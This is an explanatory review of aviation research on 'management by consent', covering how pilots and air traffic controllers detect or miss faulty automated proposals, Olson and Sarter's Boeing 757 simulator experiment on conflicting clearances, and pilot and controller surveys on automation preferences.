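# Experiments on how pilots and air traffic controllers fail when automation needs their consent

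## What management by consent is and how its failures are measured

Under management by consent, an automated system proposes an action and may not take it until a person explicitly approves. The main alternative is management by exception, in which the system acts on its own unless a person stops or overrides it. Both terms are common in aviation research. By the 1980s computers could fly an airliner along most of its route, and pilots' work had shifted towards instructing the computers, watching them and stepping in when something went wrong. Air traffic controllers, who work from the ground to keep aircraft safely apart, face a similar shift as software begins to suggest instructions for them to send.

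Approval is a safeguard only if the person giving it can tell a bad proposal from a good one. Researchers have tested whether pilots and controllers can do this by planting faults in the proposals they must approve in simulators and recording their responses. In the central experiment, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots responded to conflicting clearances (instructions or permissions from air traffic control, such as a new altitude or route).

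### Consent, exception and the scale of automation

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report on cockpit design, Charles Billings (1991) argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To be in command, they must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, they need information about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Pilots can't recognise abnormal behaviour unless they know what is normal. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilots as well, since pilots also fail unpredictably, and added that each needs to know what the other intends.

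The same report describes a continuum from direct manual control to fully autonomous operation. Management by delegation is near the middle, and an example is a pilot giving the autopilot a heading, altitude or speed to hold. Under management by consent, the automation works towards its goals by itself but needs approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, it can perform every action the flight requires, and does so unless the pilot objects. Billings's example of management by consent was the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. He knew of no earlier case in an aircraft.

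Billings liked management by consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do and lets them refuse. But he said the consent had to be informed, and he thought more research was needed on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. He also warned that pilots resent, and find ways around, tasks whose only purpose is to prove that they are paying attention. Pressing an approval button when there is nothing to check would be such a task.

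He defined the concept a little loosely, allowing that even a yaw damper, a device that suppresses an aircraft's side-to-side swing, arguably works by consent in older aircraft because pilots can switch it off. A later survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, used a stricter definition, under which the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit consent. The stricter definition is the useful one here because a pilot who merely leaves a device switched on has not approved any particular action.

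Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale became the standard reference, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) sets out a version of it. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. Management by consent is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Levels 6 and 7 are forms of management by exception. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human.

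If the person does nothing, as a distracted pilot might, the action is delayed at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. This is the practical difference between the two levels. Delay is not always safer, since an aircraft that starts its descent late ends up too high near its destination.

The scale doesn't show how much work the automation has done before it requests consent, which matters for reading the experiments. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) separates four stages: noticing information, integrating it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Consent governs the last stage. One system might show a pilot all the data and let the pilot choose an action, then request consent before carrying it out. Another might gather the data, diagnose the problem, choose the remedy and present a single button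 for approval. Both operate by consent, but a pilot using the second system has much more to reconstruct before giving meaningful approval.

### The equipment

The flight management computer stores an aircraft's route, with its altitude and speed limits, and guides the aircraft along it. Pilots use it through a keypad and a small screen. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the computer as having a "keyhole" property because it holds a lot of data but can show only a small part at once. A pilot therefore has to realise that an item needs checking and then remember which page it is on.

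Pilots give more immediate instructions through the mode control panel, a row of controls at the top centre of the instrument panel where they set the autopilot's heading, altitude and speed. *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1995) ranks the flight management computer as the most automated, followed by the mode control panel and then the hand-flown controls. Two further screens show the results. One displays attitude, altitude, speed and the active autopilot mode, and the other displays the route on a map.

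Data link carries text messages between controller and cockpit and replaces or supplements voice radio. Some versions allow loading, also called gating, in which the pilot presses a button to enter the clearance into the aircraft's flight computers instead of retyping it.

On the ground, the controller's radar display shows each aircraft as a symbol labelled with details such as its identity and altitude. Conflict-detection software projects the flight paths ahead and warns of a traffic conflict, a predicted loss of safe separation between two aircraft. In examples given by the National Research Council, software can use the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to compute the time until they meet, turn that into a priority score, highlight the pair and grey out less relevant traffic. More advanced tools also propose a resolution advisory, a manoeuvre that would resolve the conflict.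 The controller then has to check this manoeuvre against the surrounding aircraft, some of which the display may have greyed out.

### One clearance, from controller to aircraft

Suppose an airliner is nearing its destination and the controller wants it to descend to 12,000 feet by a named point on the route. Details vary by aircraft type and airline, but with data link the sequence is roughly as follows.

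1. **The controller sends the clearance.** If software suggested it, sending it is the controller's act of consent, and a single input may be enough. The controller should first have checked the new path against other traffic and considered whether the crew can comply.
2. **The crew reads the message and judges it.** Is 12,000 feet below the present altitude? Can the aircraft lose that much height in the distance left? Does the instruction clash with weather, fuel, terrain or an earlier restriction? Olson and Sarter call a clash at this point a goal conflict.
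3. **The crew accepts or refuses.** The reply is the pilot's consent to the clearance itself.
4. **The clearance enters the flight computers.** The pilot types it in or loads it with the button.
5. **The pilot confirms the change.** On Boeing aircraft a route change in the flight management computer stays provisional until a pilot presses an execute key, and that keypress is consent to what the automation will now do. To make it informed, the pilot has to compare the altered route with the clearance: the right point, the right altitude, and every other limit still in place.
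6. **The aircraft moves.** The computers adjust the controls and engines while the pilots watch the displays. From here on the arrangement is closer to management by exception, because the descent continues unless someone intervenes.

Olson's example of a change of landing runway shows why the check at step 5 matters. On the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft, entering a new runway deletes the altitude limits stored for the old approach. The designers chose this because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But when the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the aircraft to respect the old limits. Even though the clearance is sound and the pilot has entered it correctly, the aircraft will break an altitude restriction unless somebody notices that the limits are gone. Olson and Sarter call this an implementation conflict, in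 which the automation carries out the clearance by doing less, more or something other than the pilot expects.

Such faults can also take a long time to show. Olson points out that route data entered before taxiing may not affect the flight path until hours later, when the pilot's memory of the entry has faded and a relief crew may have taken over.

### Four possible outcomes

Olson expected pilots who cannot properly assess an automated action either to accept it blindly or to intervene when it was correct. A proposal can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The two failures are accepting a wrong proposal and rejecting a correct one.

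| | Person approves | Person rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sound proposal** | Correct approval | Wrongful rejection |
| **Faulty proposal** | Missed fault, if the person did not notice the fault | Correct rejection |

The rate of missed faults is the share of faulty proposals that participants approve, and the rate of wrongful rejections is the share of sound proposals that they reject. A study therefore needs both faulty and sound proposals to measure both rates. With only faulty proposals, a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and with only sound ones, by approving everything.

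An invented example shows how misleading one row can be. Two controllers each judge 100 proposals, 10 of them faulty. Controller A rejects 9 of the faulty ones and also 27 of the 90 sound ones. Controller B rejects 7 faulty and 9 sound. On faulty proposals alone A looks clearly better, with 90 per cent caught against 70. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for judgements of this kind, takes both rows into account. Let H be the share of faulty proposals a person rejects and F the share of sound ones. The theory converts each share into a position on the normal curve, written z, and measures the ability to tell faulty from sound as

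d′ = z(H) − z(F).

This is z(0.9) − z(0.3) for A and z(0.7) − z(0.1) for B, both about 1.8. The two are equally good at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, but A is readier to refuse. Whether that is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A missed fault may put two aircraft too close together. A wrongful rejection usually wastes fuel, causes delay and requires finding another solution, but when a traffic conflict is near, it also uses up time that the controller may not have.

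Experimenters can also learn little from an outcome about how the person reached it. Uncritical approval, meaning approval without the checking that would have exposed a fault, can occur in either row of the table. When the proposal is sound, it looks the same as a careful decision. A pilot may also check conscientiously and still overlook a number on a crowded page, or may see the fault, think it harmless and approve anyway. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need additional evidence, such as a record of which pages the pilot opened or an interview afterwards.

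The mix of good and bad proposals may change how people respond. Mosier and colleagues review studies by Dixon and Wickens in which participants handled several tasks in a drone simulation, helped by an imperfect aid for detecting system failures. When the aid gave many false alarms, participants began to ignore alarms and missed real failures. These studies tested alarms rather than requests for approval, but a controller who has just seen several bad proposals could plausibly become too quick to refuse the next good one.

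### Time pressure, workload and automation bias

Time pressure and workload often rise together, but they are different. Time pressure depends on how many seconds are available for the decision, while workload is everything else that demands attention during that time. A crew that receives a new route ten seconds before a turn is short of time even if the cockpit is otherwise quiet. A controller who has two minutes to consider one proposal, but must also talk to a dozen other aircraft, has a high workload but is not very short of time. An experiment that only adds traffic is likely to raise both, so its results cannot show which one made performance worse.

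Olson reviews the effects of time pressure and workload separately. Under time pressure, people use less of the available information or process it more superficially, rely more on the sources they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. High workload causes "cognitive tunnelling", a narrowing of attention to a few conspicuous cues. Very low workload also impairs monitoring, because people get bored.

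Two of the accidents he cites show the contrast. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and had to hurry. They entered R for the Rozo radio beacon, but this selected a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from the airport. The crew took almost a minute to realise this, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 over the Florida Everglades in 1972 had no such deadline. They were preoccupied with a burned-out landing gear light and did not notice the aircraft slowly descending into the ground.

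Cockpit automation tends to reduce workload in cruise, when pilots have little to do, and increase it during departure and arrival, when route and altitude changes are frequent. Pilots have to approve those changes, so many requests for consent will arrive when the crew is least able to examine them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows faulty advice without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. Under management by consent, that means missing a fault. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automation gave no warning of it. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions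 cannot prevent it. Olson likewise reports that a second pilot who confirms an entry catches relatively few errors, because both pilots understand the situation in much the same way.

A pilot can miss a fault for reasons other than automation bias, such as running out of time after starting the right check, or because the evidence was on a page that nobody had reason to open. Comparing aided pilots with people who do the same task unaided helps to separate these explanations. Mosier and colleagues describe such an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots met icing conditions in a simulator. One type of aid showed where ice had built up, another told the pilots what to do about it, and either could be wrong. Pilots performed better with correct information from either type than with no aid. Incorrect information harmed performance more when pilots received commands than when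 they received only the location of the ice. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that people who aren't shown the diagnosis may start to follow recommendations blindly.

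## What pilots say they want

*Automation management strategies* (2000), which Olson and Sarter published a year before their simulator experiment, surveyed 206 airline pilots on whether they wanted automation to need their approval. It compared management by consent with management by exception and with full automation.

Olson and Sarter's earlier conference paper, *As Long as I'm in Control* (1998), also covered pilots' preferences for and experiences with different approaches to managing automation. Because the two publications have the same authors and subject, they probably describe the same pilots, though this isn't certain. It is safer to treat them as one survey than as two that agree.

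The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it gave them control. Their preferences shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when a mistake would matter little. When asked about automation they had used, 78.2 per cent said that it had surprised them. That is a share of pilots, not flights, so it doesn't show how often surprises happen. Many pilots also found automation too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

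Overriding matters most under management by exception, where it is the pilot's only way to refuse an action. Olson reports that more than 75 per cent of the override problems pilots described involved reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control. A pilot who dislikes what the flight management computer is doing can often disconnect the autopilot quickly, but then has to fly by hand or enter a new plan. Under time pressure, this is much worse than being able to refuse the action before it starts.

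### Giving up consent when busy

The effect of task criticality is easy to understand, because approving every action is barely worth the trouble when a mistake would do little harm. The effects of time pressure and workload are more worrying, because pilots were most willing to give up consent when they would find a proposal hardest to check. People who are rushed or busy use less information and attend to fewer cues.

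Perhaps pilots know that they catch fewer faults when rushed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 proposals are faulty, and that an unhurried pilot would stop 8 of them under consent but only 5 under exception. Requiring 1,000 approvals would then stop three more faults. If haste cuts the figures to 5 and 4, the same approvals would stop only one more, and each would take seconds that the pilot badly needs. With these numbers, giving up consent when rushed could be sensible.

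The calculation depends on what overloaded pilots do with a request for approval. If they approve it without looking, consent adds only a keypress. If they leave it unanswered, the action doesn't happen, whereas under exception it would go ahead unless they vetoed it. A pilot who is too busy to check a proposal is probably too busy to veto it, so pilots still need to check proposals under exception.

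Busy pilots may also just want less to do, whether or not that makes the flight safer. The criticality result is slight evidence against this, since a pilot who only wanted less work would have little reason to keep consent for critical tasks. But such a pilot might also start by handing over the tasks that matter least. A better test would be to ask pilots to predict how many faults they would catch under each arrangement, then compare the predictions with their performance in a simulator. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson cites, pilots were worse at detecting problems under time pressure, so pilots have some reason to be cautious about checking in a hurry.

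Pilots lean towards management by exception when a clearance is urgent and towards management by consent when it is critical. The hardest case is a clearance that is both, like the one the crew accepted at Cali.

### Shared control and the wish for more automation

Tenney and colleagues had found a similar tension in 1995. They surveyed 132 pilots: 47 flew the Boeing 747-400, 46 the Airbus A320 and 39 the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The researchers had planned to ask about all six of Billings's levels of automation, but dropped the idea because they thought some of the distinctions too subtle for reliable answers. They asked about three levels instead:

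- **Unassisted:** the pilot carries out the task.
- **Shared:** the pilot and the automation each do part of the task, and the automation usually acts at the pilot's discretion.
- **Autonomous:** the automation does the task, and the pilot can turn it on or off and learns of any malfunction.

Management by consent fits best under "shared". Management by exception is harder to place because the automation can do the whole task while the pilot can still intervene. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about whether pilots prefer consent or exception.

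Pilots rated how promising they found each level and how much it concerned them, on scales from 1 to 5. The overall ratings and some individual items are below.

| | Unassisted | Shared | Autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Overall promise** | 2.68 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Keeps me involved | 4.24 | 4.14 | 3.15 |
| Reduces workload | 1.88 | 3.42 | 4.08 |
| Increases safety | 2.25 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| **Overall concern** | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
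| Complacency | 2.30 | 3.13 | 3.95 |
| Loss of pilot skills | 1.85 | 3.11 | 3.90 |

Pilots preferred shared control to autonomy because they saw as much promise in it and had less concern about it. They rated the two almost equally safe. They valued shared control for keeping them involved and informed, but expected autonomy to relieve them of more work.

Pilots rated 18 possible concerns about autonomous operation, and difficulty in detecting system errors worried them least, at 2.71. They rated it a bigger concern when flying unassisted, at 3.12. They may have been thinking of faults in the aircraft's systems, such as the hydraulics, which automation helps to reveal. If they meant errors by the automation itself, they were least worried about the problem that later simulator experiments tested.

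On other questions the pilots leaned towards consent. They preferred automation that evaluates plans and advises the crew to automation that carries out a new plan by itself, and they expected that its future recommendations would always require confirmation. But when they ranked 11 qualities of good automation, they put "dependable" first and "subordinate" only sixth. The questionnaire defined subordinate automation as automation that the pilot can countermand and that takes command only in situations specified beforehand. In a second ranking, of qualities that make automation trustworthy, the pilots put "subordinate" eighth.

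This does not fit well with Olson and Sarter's finding that control was the main reason for preferring consent, but the difference may come from how the questions were asked. Consent and exception differ mainly in who has authority, so a pilot explaining a choice between them is likely to mention control. Control is less likely to come first in a list that also includes dependability and simplicity.

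Tenney and colleagues also asked how much automation pilots wanted at different levels of workload. Each pilot rated the highest level available on their aircraft and the level they would ideally use, from 1 for unassisted performance to 5 for total automation. The two ratings did not differ significantly at low and medium workload, but at high workload the available level was significantly below the ideal. The average shortfall was no more than about 0.6 of a point on the researchers' graph. In normal flight, and in climb, cruise, descent and landing, the pilots had more automation than they would ideally use.

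The questionnaire described high workload as "time-stressed and very busy", combining two conditions that Olson and Sarter's survey kept separate. Tenney and colleagues concluded that most pilots saw the greatest need for more automation in easing the mental load of decisions made under time pressure, which fits the idea that pilots want relief. There is also some evidence that pilots recognize their own limitations, because on average they considered pilot performance a bigger obstacle to flight safety than system design. The researchers suspected that the pilots were thinking of the familiar statistic that two-thirds of accidents are blamed on pilots.

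However, pilots who want more automation under pressure may still want to give consent. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all stood for shared performance, so a pilot could ask for a higher level and still expect to approve what the automation did. Software that works out a new route, enters the data and waits for the pilot to accept or reject it would provide both. The 1995 survey is stronger evidence that busy pilots want help than that they want automation to act without their consent.

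### Where controllers draw the line

Controllers seem to draw the line in a similar place. In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier found that the "tipping point" at which controllers began to resist increasing automation came where it took decision-making away from them. Trust and job satisfaction, which researchers had often used to predict acceptance, explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation.

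This suggests a boundary on Sheridan and Verplank's scale between level 5, which is management by consent, and level 6, where management by exception begins. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a controller who only approves a finished resolution advisory contributes little to the decision.

For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 volunteer controllers at one European air traffic service. The controllers most often said they were motivated by radar work, which includes detecting and resolving traffic conflicts. Their most common complaint was having no traffic. They wanted automation to take over boring, standardised tasks and leave them the traffic conflicts. All 20 said that automation could not do their core tasks better than people, but the researchers acknowledged that the question was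 leading.

Later surveys show a similar wish to keep the final decision. Svensson and Peukert (2022), in *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control*, surveyed 113 Swedish controllers and held workshops with 35. The controllers expected automation and workload to increase, and safety and awareness of the traffic situation to decline. They did not want to become a backup for the automation. They liked existing tools partly because the controller still made the final decision. Several wanted software to handle the routine inbound clearances that every arriving aircraft needs.

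Svensson, Forsell and colleagues (2021), in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, report that controllers expected automation to increase safety as long as it worked as expected. Svensson and Peukert summarise this earlier survey as showing that controllers expected safety to decrease. The difference may be partly due to the condition that the automation works, since the controllers also feared losing their skills and then having to take over when it failed. According to Svensson and Peukert, few respondents in either the 2021 survey or an earlier one by Bekier approved of a tool that moved decisions away from the controller.

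Controllers, like pilots, prefer to keep the decision and are willing to hand over routine work. There is less support among controllers for shifting towards management by exception when workload is high. Svensson and Peukert's respondents worried that automation would allow more traffic into a sector, then fail and leave them to manage it. They also said that double-checking the system's information already added to their workload. These controllers might want a more reliable tool before they want one that acts alone.

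*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* gives another reason to doubt that handing over decisions brings relief. In this air traffic control experiment, more adaptive support (help that the system adjusts to the situation) made participants more frustrated and less accepting of it, and their workload ratings did not improve. The researchers suggested helping people integrate information instead and leaving them full authority over the decision.

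### From preference to performance

People who answer a survey about a future system have to imagine how well it works. Someone who imagines nearly perfect automation has little reason to insist on approving each action, but someone who remembers a false alarm from the previous shift may. Two respondents can therefore disagree about consent because they imagine different systems, even if they would agree about any real one.

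Experience of a particular aircraft also influences the answers. In Tenney and colleagues' survey, pilots of the 747-400, the least automated of the three aircraft, felt the greatest need for more automation at high workload. The difference persisted when the researchers compared only first officers on the Boeing and Airbus, to correct for an uneven mix of captains and first officers. Pilots also disagreed about whether a system should prevent an aircraft from exceeding its safe flight limits or just warn the crew. Only pilots of the A320, the one aircraft of the three that prevented it, favoured prevention. People may come to approve of the arrangement they know. If so, surveys taken before a system enters service could understate how acceptable it will become.

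Professional culture may also matter. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* describes interviews with pilots who had begun training for the Airbus A320 family but had not yet flown it. Pilots with and without experience of automated aircraft expressed the same kinds of concern. The researchers inferred that attitude surveys measure beliefs pilots share as a profession, as well as anything they have learned from experience. They used those beliefs to predict the pattern of answers to ten survey questions and counted nine predictions as correct, although they had already examined the data. They also observed that pilots' self-esteem depends on making their own decisions. If so, pilots may say they want control partly because they feel a pilot should. But culture can't be the whole explanation, since Bekier found the same tipping point in people who were not controllers.

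Pilots who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Tenney and colleagues recruited volunteers through notices to flight crews and paid them $150 each. Of the 160 who received the survey, 132 returned it, but this high rate covers only people who had already signed up. The survey in *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* went to more than 2,000 pilots and produced 562 usable replies. Pilots who like automation and pilots who worry about it both have reasons to respond, so it is hard to know which way the results are biased.

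Even accurate reports of what people like do not show how well they perform. Someone can value the right to refuse and still approve proposals uncritically or refuse good advice. In TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, for example, controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own earlier solutions. Pilots also get limited feedback on how well they check proposals. If a pilot approves a faulty one and nothing bad follows, perhaps because a controller corrects the error or no other aircraft is nearby, the pilot may never learn of the fault.

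## Boeing 757 pilots asked to approve conflicting clearances

Olson and Sarter's simulator experiment could reveal mistakes that might pass without consequence on an ordinary flight. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports that each of the 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to a series of air traffic control clearances. Every descent contained a different conflict, caused either by the clearance itself or by the aircraft's automation carrying it out inappropriately.

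The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, so they did not refuse or stop the proposed actions. They did worse under time pressure. They had particular trouble with implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

Several publications describe this experiment. Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports the same main findings and adds results on trust. *Research Reports* (2001), a US Federal Aviation Administration list of work done by or for its research office, includes two 1999 conference papers on pilots' informed consent. The dissertation and the 2001 article summarise their findings in almost the same words, so their agreement isn't a replication. The 1999 simulator study that Olson later cited on time pressure is also this experiment.

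### What the researchers varied

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, list four factors that might affect whether a pilot detects a conflict:

- **Conflict type:** whether the clearance was a bad one or the automation carried it out badly.
- **Time pressure:** how much time the pilot had to respond.
- **Display design:** whether the data link display used text or graphics.
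- **Loading:** whether the clearance went straight into the aircraft's computers or the pilot had to enter it.

The experiment varied the type of conflict, which earlier research had not examined, although pilots in Olson and Sarter's 1998 survey had described conflicts with the automation over both its goals and how it carried them out.

Olson and Sarter treated time pressure as a factor in its own right, although a pilot with less time may also feel busier.

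All the pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment can show when consent fails, but not whether they would have done better under management by exception.

### Five kinds of conflict

Olson and Sarter divide goal conflicts into inappropriate goals, which clash with a regulation or some other constraint on the flight, and impossible goals, which clash with the aircraft's current state. Implementation conflicts come in three kinds, shown in the last three rows below.

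| Conflict | Cockpit example | Origin of the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inappropriate goal** | The controller asks for 280 knots below 10,000 feet, where the usual US limit is 250 | Invented illustration |
| **Impossible goal** | The controller tells an aircraft at 11,000 feet to "descend" to 12,000 | Olson and Sarter's experiment, with invented altitudes |
| **Automation does less** | A programmed descent does not begin because the pilot has not enabled it | Billings's account of the Airbus A320 |
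| **Automation does more** | A change of runway also deletes the stored altitude limits | Olson's account of the Boeing 757, citing the dissertation |
| **Automation does it differently** | An entry meant as a 3.0-degree descent path produces a descent of 3,300 feet per minute | An Airbus A320 accident near Strasbourg |

In the Strasbourg accident of January 1992, as Olson describes it, the crew tried to program a gentle descent path, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a rate of descent. The aircraft came down several miles short of the runway.

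A pilot can detect a goal conflict before accepting the clearance, from the message and from facts that the pilot knows or can look up, such as the present altitude. In an implementation conflict, nothing is wrong with the message, so the pilot has to predict what the automation will do with the clearance or, before pressing the execute key, inspect what it has done.

The conflicts also call for different responses. A pilot told to descend to a higher altitude should refuse and query the controller, but one given a new parallel runway should accept the clearance, then restore the missing altitude limits. Refusing that clearance would be a wrongful rejection, even though the pilot would be right that something was amiss. A pilot with only a button to accept or reject the clearance can't give the correct response to the runway change.

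### Why pilots miss an extra action

The abstracts of the dissertation and the 2001 article give the direction of these effects but not detection rates. They attribute the effects to pilots' difficulty in forming expectations of what the automation would do and to the automation's poor feedback about what it was doing. Olson and Sarter based this explanation on the pilots' performance and on verbal protocols, records of what people say about their thinking as they work.

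In older cockpits, pilots scanned their instruments in a general pattern. According to Olson, research on highly automated aircraft shows that pilots have moved to checking particular indications to confirm that the system is behaving as expected. This saves effort, but it means that a pilot's expectations determine where the pilot looks. The runway change shows how a conscientious check can then fail:

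1. The pilot selects the new parallel runway, and the flight management computer also deletes the altitude limits.
2. The pilot expects a new runway, looks for it and finds it.
3. The pilot doesn't expect any change to the altitude limits and so doesn't look for one.
4. Nothing on the display draws attention to the deletion, and the pilot executes the change.

The pilot can catch this problem in two ways. The pilot may know that a runway change can delete the limits and check whether they are still there. Or the display may make the deletion so obvious that the pilot notices it without looking for it, which Olson's dissertation calls data-driven detection.

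This also explains why pilots have more trouble noticing when the automation does more than they expect than when it does less. If it does less, the pilot looks for a change and doesn't find it. If it does the task differently, the pilot may look in the right place and see the wrong value. If it does more, the pilot finds the expected change and may become more confident that the entry was correct.

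Expectations are useful as well as risky. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* describes interviews in which pilots generally had a strong expectation of what value they would see before they looked at an indication. This helped them take in information efficiently and recognise values that did not fit. A pilot who looked at an altitude limit expecting 12,000 feet would be well placed to notice that the limit had been removed, but after the runway change the pilot has no reason to look.

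Olson reports that nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened one page of the flight management computer still missed an error they could have found there. He blames the page's cluttered layout, which was full of numbers that looked alike.

That figure covers only the pilots who opened the page, so the best remedy depends on how many did. If, for example, 40 per cent of pilots open the page and three-quarters of those notice the error, 30 per cent of all pilots catch it. A perfect layout would raise this to only 40 per cent, because the rest would still never see the page. Getting everyone to open the existing page could raise it to 75 per cent, if the additional pilots noticed the error as often as those who opened the page unprompted. They might not, because pilots who open it unprompted may already suspect something. If more than 75 per cent of pilots already opened the page, improving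 the layout would help more.

The result for time pressure fits the same explanation. Working out the side effects of an entry and finding the right page both take time. A hurried pilot can still confirm at a glance that the runway has changed, but will probably drop the less obvious checks first.

The comparison between conflict types calls for some caution. Each descent had its own conflict, and eight descents spread over five types would leave only one or two examples of each. A conflict may be hard to detect because of its type, or because the relevant information happens to be on a page that displays it poorly. Deleted altitude limits are a case of the automation doing more, but they are also poorly displayed. Separating the effects of type and display would take several conflicts of each type, some clearly displayed and some not.

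### Knowing the rule and remembering it

Some pilots may not expect the deletion because they never learned that a runway change deletes altitude limits. Others may know this but fail to recall it when it matters, which researchers call inert knowledge. Olson gives the example of a pilot who has learned to program a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft fly while waiting, but can't remember how during a flight. Such lapses are most common with procedures that pilots seldom perform.

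Both problems may help explain why pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current type of aircraft were less likely than newer or more experienced pilots to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated data link system. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience on the job to make up for it.

This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and dividing 30 pilots by experience leaves small groups. A stronger test would be to question pilots about the automation's behaviour before the flight. If Olson is right, pilots in the middle group should know less than the others or be slower to recall what they know. If they know as much and recall it as quickly, something else is making them miss conflicts.

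### Loading and the unexpected climb

Olson reports that pilots were less likely to detect the clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude when the system loaded data link clearances automatically into the flight management computer and the mode control panel. This should be one of the easiest faults to catch, because the pilot only needs to compare the altitude in the message with the altitude on the instruments. Pilots with automatic loading also knew less about the current state of their aircraft.

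Suppose the aircraft is at 11,000 feet and the crew receives a message to descend to 12,000. A pilot who enters the altitude by hand has a chance to notice that it is higher than the current altitude. With automatic loading, the pilot can approve the message because a descent seems reasonable at this stage of the flight. The automation then has a target of 12,000 feet, so the aircraft climbs.

At this point the pilots could see that something was wrong, but some had lost track of their altitude and so did not realise that the clearance had called for a climb. They intervened late or tried to fix the wrong problem, for instance by troubleshooting an autopilot that they presumed was faulty but was working correctly. They needed to stop the climb and ask the controller what the clearance meant.

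Loading therefore affected both the decision to approve and the recovery afterwards. This matters for management by consent because a pilot who approves a faulty clearance may also fail to notice its effects and undo them. The pilots in this experiment did not know their altitude at either point. If they had known it, they could have refused the clearance or, a minute later, understood the climb.

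A misdirected intervention can be fatal, as it was at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. Olson recounts that the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots tried to continue the landing while the autopilot trimmed the nose upwards. They couldn't work out why the aircraft was resisting them and did not disengage the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots had the same difficulty in explaining what the automation was doing, although nobody had approved a faulty proposal in this case.

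In this experiment, automatic loading made pilots less aware of a basic fact on which the decision depended, but it isn't necessarily harmful overall. Olson cites other research in which automation helped pilots detect failures by reducing their workload without removing the feedback they needed. He also notes that pilots freed from the details of control may have more attention for the route ahead and its hazards.

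### Two results on trust

Olson's dissertation found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems went with poor detection.

The result for air traffic control makes sense, because a pilot who trusts controllers has little reason to suspect a clearance and may assume that a strange one has a good explanation. If this explains the result, trust in controllers should matter mainly for goal conflicts and much less for implementation conflicts, in which the controller has done nothing wrong. Comparing the effect of trust across the two types would test this.

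Distrustful pilots caught less in this experiment, which is surprising. Complacency is usually understood as excessive trust, in which people stop checking a system because they think it is reliable. On that view, distrustful pilots should check more and catch more.

Perhaps distrust was a sign of poor understanding. Pilots who don't know how the automation works will trust it less after it surprises them repeatedly. They would also be unable to predict what a runway change will do. In that case distrust doesn't cause missed faults, and making these pilots more trusting wouldn't help them unless they also learned how the system behaves. This reading fits best with Olson and Sarter's general explanation.

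Distrustful pilots may also have been watching for the wrong kind of problem. They might have looked for malfunctions, such as an autopilot drifting off its assigned heading, but the flight management computer is working as designed when it deletes the altitude limits. The pilots who blamed the autopilot for the unexpected climb made this kind of mistake, although it isn't known whether they were the ones with low trust.

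A third possibility is that the pilots rated their trust after the flights, and those who had struggled with the automation rated it lower as a result. Ratings taken before the flights would rule this out. To test the explanation based on understanding, researchers would also need to compare pilots who understand the system equally well but trust it to different degrees.

Whatever the cause, the result suggests that pilots don't miss faults simply because they are complacent. It also casts doubt on whether warning them not to trust the automation would help. Such a warning gives them a reason to check but doesn't tell them what to check.

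### What Olson and Sarter recommended

The dissertation proposes improving coordination between pilots and automation by presenting and sharing information better. Olson's later review draws on this proposal and other research to give advice on design, procedures and training.

Much of the design advice is based on the fact that automation can't ask clarifying questions. If a captain asked a human colleague to change the runway, the colleague could ask whether to keep the altitude limits. The designers of the flight management computer had to guess the answer in advance, and the pilot alone has to uncover any misunderstanding.

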